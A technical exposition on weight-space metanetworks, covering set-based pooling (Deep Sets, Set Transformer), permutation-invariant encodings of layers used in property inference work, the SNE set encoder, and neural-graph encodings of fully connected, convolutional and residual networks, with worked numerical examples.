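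That matters only if the task needs a function the model cannot compute. Wagstaff and colleagues trained models to predict the median of sets drawn from a few standard distributions, varying the size of the set and the width of the sum. Widening the sum reduced the error until it reached a certain width, after which there was no further improvement. That width rose roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it, which they attribute to the models learning to estimate the median for those distributions instead of computing it exactly. Predicting a network's accuracy may not require an exact computation either, since layer statistics worked about as well for it as flat vectors. But a narrow sum could fail on a property that depends on the exact combination of many neurons.

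### Sum, mean and maximum

Addition is only one way of pooling, or combining many vectors into one regardless of their order. The mean and the maximum of each entry are also common. Applied directly to the numbers, without any $\phi$, they give:

| Multiset | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 5} | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| {4, 4} | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| {3, 5, 5} | 13 | 4.33 | 5 |
| {3, 3, 5, 5} | 16 | 4 | 5 |

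The maximum separates {3, 5} from {4, 4}, but the sum and the mean do not. A better $\phi$ fixes this, for example one that outputs each element's square as well as the element itself. Whatever $\phi$ is, the mean cannot separate {3, 5} from {3, 3, 5, 5}, because duplicating every element doubles both the total and the count, and the maximum cannot separate either of these sets from {3, 5, 5}, because extra copies never change it.

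Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that for elements from a countable universe and a suitable $\phi$, the sum preserves the whole multiset, the mean only the proportions of its elements, and the maximum only which elements occur. They also compared the three in models that classify graphs by pooling over each node's neighbours. In two datasets of graphs from Reddit, all nodes started with the same description, so the mean over neighbours was the same at every node. Models that used the mean scored 50.0% with two classes and 20.0% with five, no better than guessing, while models that used the sum scored 92.4% and 57.5%. On the seven other datasets the gap was at most 6 points, and on one the mean did better.

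The Reddit result is an extreme case. Xu and colleagues note that the mean is as powerful as the sum when elements are varied and rarely repeat. Trained weights normally meet this condition. If all sets have the same known size, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it loses no information compared with the sum. When set sizes vary, the mean also keeps the pooled values on a similar scale.

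*Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) proves that distinguishing all multisets of $n$ real numbers takes at least $n$ pooled statistics, whichever statistics are used. This is in line with the width limit for sums. The paper's model combines the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation.

Training can fall far short of what a pooling operation can represent. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) trained models to return the largest number in a set. The average error was 0.14 with maximum pooling, 1.90 with the sum and 2.13 with the mean, even though a sum can approximate the maximum as closely as desired.

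One response is to let training choose the pooling. *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method based on the power mean, which raises positive numbers to a power $p$, averages them and takes the $p$th root, with $p$ adjusted during training. For {3, 5} the result is 4 at $p = 1$ and 4.67 at $p = 10$, and it approaches the maximum of 5 as $p$ grows.

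### Relating elements to each other

In all these models, $\phi$ processes each element alone, which makes some simple tasks awkward, such as counting the distinct elements in {3, 5, 5}. A model that could compare elements before pooling could score each one as 1 divided by its number of copies, then add the scores to get 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. But $\phi(5)$ is the same whether the set contains one 5 or ten, so $\rho$ has to infer the repetitions from the total.

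Zaheer and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a layer that returns one number for each element:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\lambda x_i + \gamma \sum_j x_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function and training sets $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. With $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = -1/2$ and no activation, the list (3, 5) becomes (−1, 1), and (5, 3) becomes (1, −1). The layer is therefore permutation equivariant. Zaheer and colleagues proved that a standard layer without biases that maps $M$ numbers to $M$ numbers is equivariant only if its weight matrix has this pattern, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. For 512 elements, that reduces 262,144 free weights to two. Several such layers can come before the pooling step, and the whole model remains invariant.

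Each element still receives only a total over the others, however, and not a comparison with each of them. The Set Transformer of Lee and colleagues makes those comparisons through attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Its set attention block computes three vectors from each element by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that element $i$ gives to element $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

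$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the division, called a softmax, makes each element's weights add up to 1. The block computes the weighted average $\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$, adds it to element $i$, and passes the result through a small network that all elements share. The block runs several of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices.

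The block outputs a set of the same size, in which each element's vector also reflects its relations to the others. Stacking blocks captures relations among larger groups. The block is permutation equivariant because its attention weights depend only on the elements' contents. Language models add information about each word's position to make order matter, a step that Lee and colleagues omit.

Comparing every element with every other takes a lot of computation for large sets. For 512 elements, it takes 262,144 comparisons. A variant of the block needs fewer because it uses a small number of learned vectors as intermediaries. It first collects information from the elements into these vectors, then passes it from the vectors back to the elements. With 16 intermediaries, this takes 2 × 16 × 512 = 16,384 comparisons.

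A separate pooling block reduces the set to one vector. It works like the set attention block, except that the query comes from a learned vector called a seed instead of from an element. Since the seed is a parameter of the model and the block sums over all elements, the order of the elements doesn't affect the result.

A simplified version of the block shows what the seed does. Each number is its own key and value, the seed is a single number used as the query, and the other parts of the block are left out. For {3, 5}, a seed of 0 gives both elements equal weight and returns the mean, 4. A seed of 1 gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88 and returns 4.76. A seed of 5 returns almost exactly 5. Training can therefore move the pooling from the mean towards the maximum by adjusting the seed. In the test of predicting the largest number in a set, the Set Transformer's average error was 0.21, close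 to that of maximum pooling.

Because softmax weights add up to 1, duplicating every element halves each weight and leaves the result of this pooling unchanged, as with the mean. The set attention block has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any invariant function, but the proof replaces the softmax with another function so that the pooling block can compute a sum. The softmax version they normally use cannot distinguish {3, 5} from {3, 3, 5, 5}. This limitation does not matter when all the sets have the same size.

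The experiments test the two kinds of block separately. One task was to count the different characters in a set of 6 to 10 handwritten images. A model with mean pooling and neither block was right 43.8% of the time. Adding only the pooling block raised this to 45.7%, adding only set attention blocks raised it to 56.6%, and using both raised it to 60.4%. Comparing the images clearly helped most. In a task that required finding four clusters among image vectors, the pooling block, which used one seed for each cluster, made the larger difference.

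Attention helped less with large sets. In recognising three-dimensional objects from 5,000 points each, a model with neither set attention blocks nor the pooling block reached 89.3% accuracy. A model that used mean pooling and the set attention blocks that need less computation reached 90.4%, but replacing the mean with the pooling block lowered accuracy to 87.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that so many points already contain enough information to identify the object, so modelling how the points relate adds little.

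## Encoding a network as a group of sets

In *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) encoded a trained network for a set model by making each layer a set and each neuron an element of it. Ganju's thesis of the same year had found a group of sets more effective than a sorted vector or a graph. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) still called the design the state of the art for property inference from a model's parameters.

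### Layers as sets of neurons

Berthold describes the encoding in detail and follows it in her own metanetwork, changing only the final prediction. The metanetwork works through the input network one layer at a time:

1. For each neuron in the layer, it lists the neuron's incoming weights and its bias.
2. It appends the vectors that it has already computed for all the neurons in the previous layer. Berthold calls these the context. The first hidden layer has no context, because its inputs are data and not neurons.
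3. It passes this list through a small network φ, which all neurons in the layer share. The output is the neuron's vector.
4. It adds up the vectors of all the neurons in the layer, which gives one vector for the layer.
5. After the last layer, it joins the layer vectors end to end and passes them to a network ρ, which gives the answer.

Write $N_i^t$ for the vector of neuron $i$ in layer $t$, $w_i^t$ and $b_i^t$ for its incoming weights and bias, and $n$ for the number of neurons in layer $t-1$. Then

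$$N_i^t = \phi_t\big(w_i^t,\; b_i^t,\; N_1^{t-1}, \dots, N_n^{t-1}\big), \qquad L_t = \sum_i N_i^t,$$

and the answer for a network with $T$ layers is $\rho(L_1, \dots, L_T)$.

Berthold's input networks predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They have 509 input features, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and an output layer. Every φ returns a vector of 8 numbers, so the lists that φ receives have these lengths:

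| Layer | Weights and bias | Context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 510 | 0 | 510 |
| Second hidden | 33 | 32 × 8 = 256 | 289 |
| Third hidden | 17 | 16 × 8 = 128 | 145 |
| Output | 9 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 73 |

The four layer vectors together have 32 numbers, and ρ receives nothing else.

EPFL dlab's *property inference attacks* (2021), an open-source implementation of this and other attacks, uses a single linear layer for ρ. Each neuron therefore adds its own separate contribution to the score for each possible answer. Combinations of neurons in the same layer can affect the score only through the context that the next layer receives.

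The context is needed because a weight means little unless we know what it multiplies. Berthold gives the example of a neuron that adds up its inputs. If those inputs are differences between features, the neuron computes something quite unlike a sum of the features.

### Swapping two neurons

The small network $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is enough to test whether the encoding ignores neuron order. Its hidden neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1. Call their vectors $A = \phi_1(1)$ and $B = \phi_1(-1)$. Swapping the incoming weights, the outgoing weights or both gives four flat vectors, which compute two different functions:

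| Flat vector | Function | List for the output neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 3, 5) | 3 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x) | 3, 5, A, B |
| (−1, 1, 5, 3) | 3 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x) | 5, 3, B, A |
| (−1, 1, 3, 5) | 5 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x) | 3, 5, B, A |
| (1, −1, 5, 3) | 5 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x) | 5, 3, A, B |

The hidden layer's vector is $A + B$ in all four cases, so it does not depend on the order of the hidden neurons. Everything else depends on how $\phi_2$ processes the output neuron's list.

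Without the context, $\phi_2$ would receive (3, 5) for the networks in the first and third rows, which compute different functions. The context distinguishes them because A and B come in a different order. The networks in the first two rows also have different lists, but they compute the same function. The encoding gives them the same answer only if the output of $\phi_2$ stays the same when the two weights swap places and their context moves with them.

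An ordinary fully connected network is sensitive to the order of the weights it receives, because each of its units has a separate coefficient for each position in the list. For example, a unit that computes twice the first weight plus the second gives 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 for the original network and 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 for the reordered copy. Berthold's φ networks are fully connected, with one or two layers. Those in the EPFL code are also fully connected, with 64 hidden units, and take the weights and the context in their stored order. Neither version is permutation invariant by design. Both are reimplementations, so they do not show how Ganju and colleagues' own code treated the order, though Berthold reports only one departure from the original workflow.

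Suri and Evans attribute the design's invariance to the sum over each layer's neurons. This sum makes a layer's vector independent of the order in which the metanetwork adds up that layer's neurons, but it doesn't correct for the order in which the next layer receives them.

In a deeper network, reordering the first hidden layer changes the lists for the second layer. This can change the second layer's vectors, which are the context for the third. In Berthold's metanetwork, only the first 8 of the 32 numbers that reach ρ are then sure to stay the same. Reordering the last hidden layer instead leaves 24 of them unchanged.

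This may matter little for the networks in her experiments. The first hidden layer has 32 × 510 = 16,320 parameters, about 96% of the total. Its weights apply to input features, whose order is fixed, so φ should treat each neuron's weights as an ordered list, and the sum then correctly removes the order of the neurons. If the share of women in the training data mainly affects the weights on the input features, most of the evidence is in this layer. Good results on such networks therefore don't show that the whole encoding is invariant. An implicit neural representation with one input, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output would be a harder test, because only 64 of its 1,153 parameters are in the first layer.

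The encoding also ignores the order of the output neurons, which it should keep because these neurons have fixed meanings. Both implementations add up the output neurons' vectors, so exchanging the neurons for "earns more than $50,000" and "earns less" reverses every prediction but leaves all the layer vectors unchanged. A classifier and its opposite therefore get the same answer. This is unlikely to cause trouble in property inference, where the analyst trains all the shadow models with the same labels and the reversed networks never occur. Passing the output neurons' vectors to ρ in their fixed order would avoid the problem.

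### Losing the wiring

Since the trouble comes from ordered lists inside the elements, one might instead treat each layer's weights as a set of separate numbers. The original network then becomes the two sets {1, −1} and {3, 5}. Swapping the hidden neurons cannot change these sets.

But all four networks in the table have the same two sets. No choice of φ and ρ can distinguish the two functions, regardless of size or training time, because the input is the same for both. The sets omit the wiring, meaning which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron. The layer statistics described earlier lose the wiring for the same reason.

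*Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline that goes further and treats the weights as one unordered set. The set {1, −1, 3, 5} also describes a network with incoming weights 3 and 5 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, which computes relu(3x) − relu(5x) = −2 relu(x). This function is never positive, while the original function is never negative.

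Keeping the context does not help if its order is removed separately from that of the weights, because this loses which weight goes with which vector. Suppose $\phi_2$ received the sum of the output neuron's weights and the sum of the hidden neurons' vectors. These sums are 8 and $A + B$ for all four networks, so they do not distinguish the networks.

### Pairing each weight with its sending neuron

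Pairing each weight with the vector of the neuron it comes from, before removing the order, fixes this problem. The output neuron of the original network then has the set of pairs {(3, A), (5, B)}. In the reordered copy, that neuron has {(5, B), (3, A)}, which is the same set. In the two networks that compute the other function, it has {(3, B), (5, A)}, so the encoding still distinguishes the two functions.

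A set model can process the pairs by passing each one through a shared network ψ and adding up the results:

$$N_i^t = \phi_t\Big(b_i^t,\; \sum_j \psi_t\big(w_{ij}^t,\, N_j^{t-1}\big)\Big).$$

Here $w_{ij}^t$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the previous layer to neuron $i$. If each hidden neuron's vector is its incoming weight and ψ multiplies the two parts of a pair, the inner sum is the sum of products from the first section. This sum is −2 for the original network and its copy, and +2 for the other function.

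The same argument covers networks of any depth. The inputs have a fixed order, so each can have a permanent label in place of a neuron vector. Now suppose a later layer is reordered and each neuron in it keeps its vector. Every neuron in the next layer then has the same pairs in a different order, so its sum and its vector stay the same. If that next layer is reordered too, its vectors move with their neurons, and the same reasoning applies to the layer after it. If the output neurons are kept in order, the metanetwork is invariant to every reordering of the hidden neurons but can still tell individual inputs and outputs apart.

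By the Deep Sets theorem, the inner sum can preserve all the information in the pairs if it is wide enough. However, ψ runs once for every weight, whereas the original φ runs once for every neuron. For two neighbouring layers of 512 neurons and vectors of 8 numbers, the original φ runs 512 times on lists of 512 + 1 + 512 × 8 = 4,609 numbers, while ψ runs 262,144 times on lists of 9. But ψ needs far fewer parameters, and its size does not depend on layer width, so the same ψ can process wide and narrow layers.

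An ordinary φ could learn something similar, but it would need a group of hidden units for each sending neuron, with the same coefficients in every group. Training on reordered copies of the shadow models would move it toward this, whereas ψ has the same coefficients for every pair from the start.

### Convolutional layers

The original encoding handles only fully connected layers, where a single weight joins each pair of neurons. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a four-dimensional block. Its dimensions are the height $k_1$ and width $k_2$ of the filter, the number of input channels $c_{in}$ and the number of output channels $c_{out}$. Suri and Evans reshape this block into a matrix of size

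$$(k_1 \times k_2 \times c_{in},\; c_{out}).$$

Each column contains all the weights that lead to one output channel and forms one element of the set, so an output channel takes the place of a neuron. The rest of the encoding works as before. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 16 input channels and 16 output channels becomes a set of 16 elements, each with 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights and a bias.

The weights within a column keep their order because their positions in the filter matter. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 1) over two neighbouring pixels subtracts the left pixel from the right one, so it gives 1 where a dark pixel (0) is followed by a bright one (1). With the weights swapped, it gives −1 at the same place. An encoding that treated the weights in a column as a set could not distinguish these two filters, which detect opposite edges.

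But a column also fixes the order of the input channels. After the first convolutional layer, these are the previous layer's output channels, whose order is arbitrary. Suri and Evans say their reshaping captures invariance across the output channels. With an ordinary φ, it has the same gap as the fully connected version, because reordering one layer's channels rearranges the next layer's columns.

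Pairing also works here, with each pair consisting of the vector of one input channel and the $k_1 \times k_2$ weights, in their fixed order, that join that channel to one output channel. In the example, ψ would receive 9 weights and a vector for each of the 16 input channels. The sum over these 16 pairs would depend on the positions of the weights inside the filters but not on the order of the channels.

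Where a convolutional layer feeds a fully connected layer, the encoding should group weights by channel. Suppose the last convolutional layer has 4 channels, each giving a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. The network flattens these into a list of 36 numbers, so every neuron in the next layer has 36 incoming weights. These weights can only be reordered in blocks of 9, because moving a channel moves its whole grid. Each pair should therefore contain a block of 9 weights and the vector of the channel they apply to.

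Suri and Evans's extension let them attack networks with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained from scratch on photographs of faces. They found that one or a few layers usually held most of the information about the property. An encoding with a separate vector for each layer lets the analyst leave out the other layers and train a metanetwork that needs less computation.

### A set encoder for different architectures

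The metanetworks of Ganju and colleagues and of Suri and Evans have a separate φ for each layer, and each φ takes an input of fixed length. A metanetwork trained on one architecture therefore cannot process another. Andreis and colleagues designed their Set-based Neural Network Encoder (SNE) to avoid this restriction. Its sets contain pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons, and the same encoder processes every layer.

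One of their test cases is a zoo of implicit neural representations with one input, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output, each trained to reproduce a sine wave. The weight matrix between the hidden layers has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. SNE processes such a network in four stages:

1. It writes each layer's weights as a list and cuts the list into chunks of equal size. With chunks of 32, the matrix between the hidden layers gives 32 chunks, each with the incoming weights of one neuron. If the last chunk is too short, SNE fills it up with zeros and records which entries are padding. The biases go through the same steps separately.
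2. A chunk encoder treats the numbers in a chunk as a set. It compares them with one another through the attention blocks of the Set Transformer, then pools them into one vector.
3. A layer encoder does the same with the chunk vectors, and the result is one vector for the layer.
4. A network encoder combines the layer vectors into a single vector for the whole network, from which a small predictor estimates the property of interest.

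For convolutional layers, SNE cuts up only the input and output dimensions and keeps the weights of each small filter grid together.

Chunking reduces the computation attention needs. Comparing all 1,024 weights with one another would take 1,048,576 comparisons. Comparing them only within 32 chunks of 32 weights takes 32,768, and comparing the chunk vectors adds 1,024. SNE can also encode the chunks one after another, which keeps memory use manageable for large networks. Attention and pooling accept sets of any size, so the number of chunks and layers can vary between input networks.

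Andreis and colleagues choose the chunk size to keep weights of the same neuron together. This is easy when the layers are 32 neurons wide, but no single size works for every architecture. A fully connected layer with 20 inputs and 10 outputs has 200 weights, which need 24 zeros of padding to fill 7 chunks of 32. If SNE cuts the list as described, the first chunk contains all 20 weights of one neuron and 12 of the next.

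### Labels for position

A set encoder has no information about where its elements come from, so SNE adds position labels like those language models use for words. One label gives the layer's type, fully connected or convolutional, and another gives its depth in the network. SNE adds the depth label again in the layer encoder and the network encoder.

Labels for type and depth alone would not preserve the wiring, because all the weights in a layer would have the same labels. The small network would again be the sets {1, −1} and {3, 5}, now marked as layer 1 and layer 2. The formulas in the paper show only these two kinds of label, but Andreis and colleagues also write that SNE encodes the positions of its "input and output vectors", and that this makes it sensitive to neuron order. Position labels of that kind would distinguish (1, −1, 3, 5) from (1, −1, 5, 3). But they would also distinguish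 (1, −1, 3, 5) from its reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3), so the encoding would have the same problem as the flat vector.

SNE has a further difficulty because it encodes each layer independently. In Ganju and colleagues' design, φ receives context that identifies the neuron each weight comes from. SNE combines information from different layers only in the network encoder, after reducing each layer to a single vector. For SNE to recognise that the original and its copy compute the same function, the layer vectors must record that the incoming weights are in the order (1, −1) and the outgoing weights in the order (3, 5). The network encoder needs both orders to distinguish reversing both, which leaves the function unchanged, from reversing only one, which changes it. SNE therefore has to preserve the arbitrary order through two rounds of pooling before it can safely discard it.

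### A penalty for unequal answers

Andreis and colleagues train SNE to ignore the arbitrary order by adding a penalty to its loss, which they take from work by Moskalev and colleagues. In the notation used earlier, with $v$ for the input network's parameters, $g$ for a neuron permutation and Ψ for the metanetwork, the loss for one input network is

$$\text{prediction error} + \nu \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Psi(v) - \Psi(g \cdot v) \rVert^2,$$

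where ν sets the strength of the penalty. If a metanetwork gave 11 for the original network and 13 for its reordered copy, like the unit in the earlier test, the penalty would be ½ × 2² = 2, and training would move the two answers closer together.

The penalty uses only permutations that preserve the network's function. It never pairs the network (1, −1, 5, 3) with (1, −1, 3, 5), so the metanetwork can still give them different answers. The prediction error is also needed, because a metanetwork that gave every network the same answer would have zero penalty.

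The alternative is weight tying, which builds the symmetry into the metanetwork by forcing some of its weights to be equal, as the shared ψ does. Andreis and colleagues correctly object that the weight-tied designs they compare with must be built for one architecture and process all its layers together, but weight tying in general does not have these limits. The paired encoding derived above also shares its weights, and its ψ can process layers of any width. If all layers use the same φ and ψ and the metanetwork pools the layer vectors, it can handle different depths as well.

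Andreis and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee that the penalty teaches the correct invariance, but the result they cite is weaker. It assumes a linear model, which SNE is not, and establishes that minimising the penalty leaves the largest singular value of the model's weight matrix no greater than it was before training. This value measures how strongly a linear model's output can change when its input changes. Keeping it from growing limits the effect of a reordering but does not make the outputs equal.

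Their measurement is stronger evidence. For five function-preserving permutations of the sine-wave networks, the penalty after training was about 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.00000004 between answers. This is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, and learned invariance is rarely so exact. However, SNE may have come to ignore all order within layers, including the wiring, which would also bring the penalty to zero. Measuring the same difference for permutations that change the function would show whether it had.

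Andreis and colleagues also removed parts of SNE one at a time and had it predict the frequency of the sine waves. The frequencies were spread evenly between 0.5 and 10, so always guessing the middle would give a mean squared error of about 7.5. The complete SNE had an error of 0.098. This rose to 0.156 without the penalty and to 2.2 without the labels for layer depth. With all the position labels and the hierarchy of encoders removed, the error was 7.45, no better than guessing. Using the penalty to train SNE to ignore neuron order helped on this task, but much less than labelling which layer each weight came from.

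Chunk sizes from 4 to 16 gave similar errors, between 0.090 and 0.118, but chunks of 32 reduced the error to 0.056. At that size, each chunk of the matrix between the hidden layers contains exactly one neuron's incoming weights. This may be why it worked best, although the results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

A penalty can in principle teach any symmetry for which one can generate equivalent copies of a network. For networks with branches, such as ResNets, Andreis and colleagues propose marking the extra connections with special labels and using the penalty for whatever symmetries those blocks have. The analyst must know these symmetries in advance, because the penalty applies only to the copies the analyst includes.

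## Encoding a network as a graph

Pairing each weight with the neuron it comes from describes a network by its connections, and a graph does this for the whole network at once. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and both can carry numbers called features. Ganju tried a graph encoding in a 2018 thesis. In 2023, the workshop paper *Neural Networks Are Graphs!* proposed turning networks into graphs so that standard graph neural networks could process them. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, by Kofinas and colleagues, then gave rules for encoding many kinds of layer and called the result a neural graph.

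### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

In the neural graph of a fully connected network, every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. The node's feature is the neuron's bias, or 0 for inputs, which have no bias. Each weight is the feature of a directed edge from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next.

One can write the graph as a list $V$ of node features and a square matrix $E$ of edge features, with a row and a column for every node. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight from node $i$ to node $j$, or 0 if no edge joins them. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

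$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_1^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & W_2^\top \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ b_1 \\ b_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three block rows stand for the input, hidden and output neurons. The weight matrices appear transposed because $W_1$ and $W_2$ have one row per receiving neuron, while $E$ has one row per sending neuron. Each further layer adds a block just above the diagonal.

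The small network $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ has four nodes: the input $x$, the hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output $y$. All its biases are zero. With the nodes in that order, its matrix is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the hidden neurons exchanges the second and third rows, and also the second and third columns:

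$$E' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the matrix for the reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3). The two matrices describe the same graph with the hidden nodes renamed. In both, one path from $x$ to $y$ has the weights 1 and 3, and the other has −1 and 5. The network (1, −1, 5, 3) computes a different function. One of its paths has the weights 1 and 5, and the other has −1 and 3, so no renaming of nodes turns its graph into the original one.

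The same holds for larger networks. If a permutation matrix $P$ renumbers all the nodes, $V$ becomes $PV$ and $E$ becomes $PEP^\top$. When $P$ keeps every neuron in its own layer, it consists of one smaller permutation matrix $P_l$ per layer, and the block $W_l^\top$ becomes

$$P_{l-1}W_l^\top P_l^\top = (P_lW_lP_{l-1}^\top)^\top.$$

Renumbering the graph's nodes is the same as the neuron permutation described in the first section. A metanetwork whose output does not depend on node numbering is therefore invariant to neuron permutations, and graph neural networks have this property by design.

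Most of $E$ is empty. An implicit neural representation with one input, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 66 nodes, so $E$ has 4,356 entries, but only 1,088 hold weights. Software can save memory by storing only a list of the edges that exist.

### Labels for inputs, outputs and layers

Renumbering the nodes can also swap inputs or outputs, even though each has a fixed meaning. For example, a network without hidden neurons might compute 2 × area − age for a house. Its graph has two input nodes, joined to the output node by edges with weights 2 and −1. A network that computes 2 × age − area has the same graph but gives different answers, so the encoding must distinguish the two networks.

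Kofinas and colleagues solve this by adding learned vectors, called labels, to the node features. Each input and output node has its own label, so the graph records which input is the area. All hidden nodes in a layer share one label.

Giving each hidden node its own label would bring back the arbitrary order, as position labels within a layer do in a set encoding. The small network and its reordered copy would then have different graphs.

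The nodes in each hidden layer share a label, which gives the metanetwork their depth in the network. The connections already imply this depth, but a graph neural network would need several steps to infer it, because each step only passes information between neighbouring nodes. Graph models also apply the same functions at every node, and the label lets them still learn to treat a weight in the first layer differently from one in the third. Kofinas and colleagues found that their metanetworks classified implicit neural representations less accurately without the labels.

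Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, developed a graph encoding at about the same time and stated the role of labels more formally. They consider rearrangements of the nodes that preserve all connections and leave every input and output node in place. For fully connected networks, they prove that these are exactly the reorderings of neurons within hidden layers. No neuron can move to another layer, because that would change the length of the longest path to it from an input.

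They also prove, going through the network layer by layer, that such a rearrangement never changes its function.

### Channels and filters

In a convolutional network, channels take the place of neurons, so Kofinas and colleagues make each channel a node, again with its bias as the node's feature. The features of an edge from an input channel to an output channel are the filter weights connecting them, listed in a fixed order, so a 3 × 3 filter gives each edge 9 features. Reordering the channels only renumbers the nodes, while moving a weight within a filter changes the edge's features, as it should.

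Networks often combine filters of different sizes, but a graph neural network needs the same number of features on every edge. Kofinas and colleagues therefore choose a maximum filter size for each experiment and pad smaller filters with zeros. If the maximum is 7 × 7, every edge has 49 features, and a 3 × 3 filter is stored as 9 weights and 40 zeros. If the zeros surround the filter evenly and the image has a correspondingly wider border, the padded filter computes the same output as the original.

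Convolutional networks usually end in fully connected layers, whose edges each have a single weight. We can either give these edges their own format and process them separately, or treat them as 1 × 1 filters and pad them too. Padding lets the metanetwork process all edges alike, but it adds 48 zeros to each weight in the example. Kofinas and colleagues tried both options and chose between them for each experiment.

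The step from grids to single numbers can be difficult to encode. Many modern networks average each channel's grid into one number before the fully connected layers, so one node per channel is still enough. Older designs pass every number in every grid to the next layer. In the earlier example of 4 channels with 3 × 3 grids, that layer receives 36 numbers, and each of its neurons has a separate weight for each number.

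Kofinas and colleagues propose two ways to represent this. The first makes nine copies of each channel's node, one per grid position, and copies the node's incoming edges each time. If the previous layer has 16 channels, its 16 × 4 = 64 edges become 576. The second keeps the four nodes and adds a layer of 36 extra nodes, each joined to its channel's node by an edge of value 1. This needs only 64 + 36 = 100 edges. In both, the graph depends on the size of the image, and nodes for different grid positions need different labels because the positions are not interchangeable.

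### Activation functions, residual connections and normalisation

A network's output depends on its activation functions as well as its weights. With the same weights but no activation function, the small network would compute 3x − 5x = −2x and return −4 instead of 6 at $x = 2$. When all the networks in a zoo use the same activation, the metanetwork can learn its effect during training. For zoos with mixed activations, Kofinas and colleagues add a learned vector for each activation function to the features of the nodes that use it.

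A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of that layer or a later one, so that $y = f(x) + x$. Since $x$ equals the identity matrix times $x$, a graph can represent the connection as edges with the value 1, each joining an input neuron to the output neuron in the same position.

These edges have no trainable weights, but they restrict which reorderings are allowed. Two layers of 16 channels have 16! × 16!, or about 4.4 × 10²⁶, joint orderings. If a residual connection joins them, both layers must use the same ordering, which leaves 16!, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. Reordering the weights of only one layer would make the edges of value 1 join different pairs of channels, which changes both the graph and the function. The penalty of Andreis and colleagues requires the analyst to work out such restrictions in advance, but in the graph encoding they follow from the edges.

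The graph encoding also works for irregular networks. In the model zoo that Kofinas and colleagues built, residual connections can join layers of unequal width, but they reach only as many channels as the narrower layer has. When a layer with 8 channels feeds one with 16 through a residual connection, only half of the wider layer's channels have an incoming residual edge. Channels with this edge cannot be swapped with channels without it, and the graph shows this without any special rule.

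Normalisation layers standardise the numbers that pass through a network, then multiply each by a learned scale $\gamma$ and add a learned shift $\beta$. Kofinas and colleagues represent the scale and shift step, $\gamma \odot x + \beta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, as a linear layer in which each neuron connects only to its counterpart. For 32 channels, they add 32 nodes with the shifts as features and 32 edges with the scales as features. Lim and colleagues add two nodes per normalisation layer, one for the scale and one for the shift, and connect both to all 32 channels with 64 edges.

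Neither graph has an edge for the standardising step, although this step differs between methods. Layer normalisation uses averages over the features of a single example, while batch normalisation uses averages over many examples. Lim and colleagues mark the nodes with the type of normalisation so that the metanetwork can distinguish the two methods. After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance for each channel. These also affect the network's function, so an encoding has to include them, for example by absorbing them into the scale and shift.

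Nodes can also carry information from running the network. Kofinas and colleagues feed a few learned inputs through the input network and record every neuron's outputs, which they call probe features. For the small network and the input 2, the nodes $x$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ get the values 2, 2, 0 and 6. These values move with their neurons when the neurons are reordered, so they preserve the symmetry. Computing them requires running the network, while the rest of the encoding needs only the network's parameters and architecture.

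### One edge for each parameter

The most literal graph of a neural network has one node for every number the network computes and one edge for every multiplication by a weight. Lim and colleagues call this the computation graph. A fully connected network uses each weight once, so its graph has one edge per weight. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. For example, a 2 × 2 filter that moves over a 4 × 4 image in steps of two pixels has 4 weights but covers four positions, so its computation graph has 16 edges.

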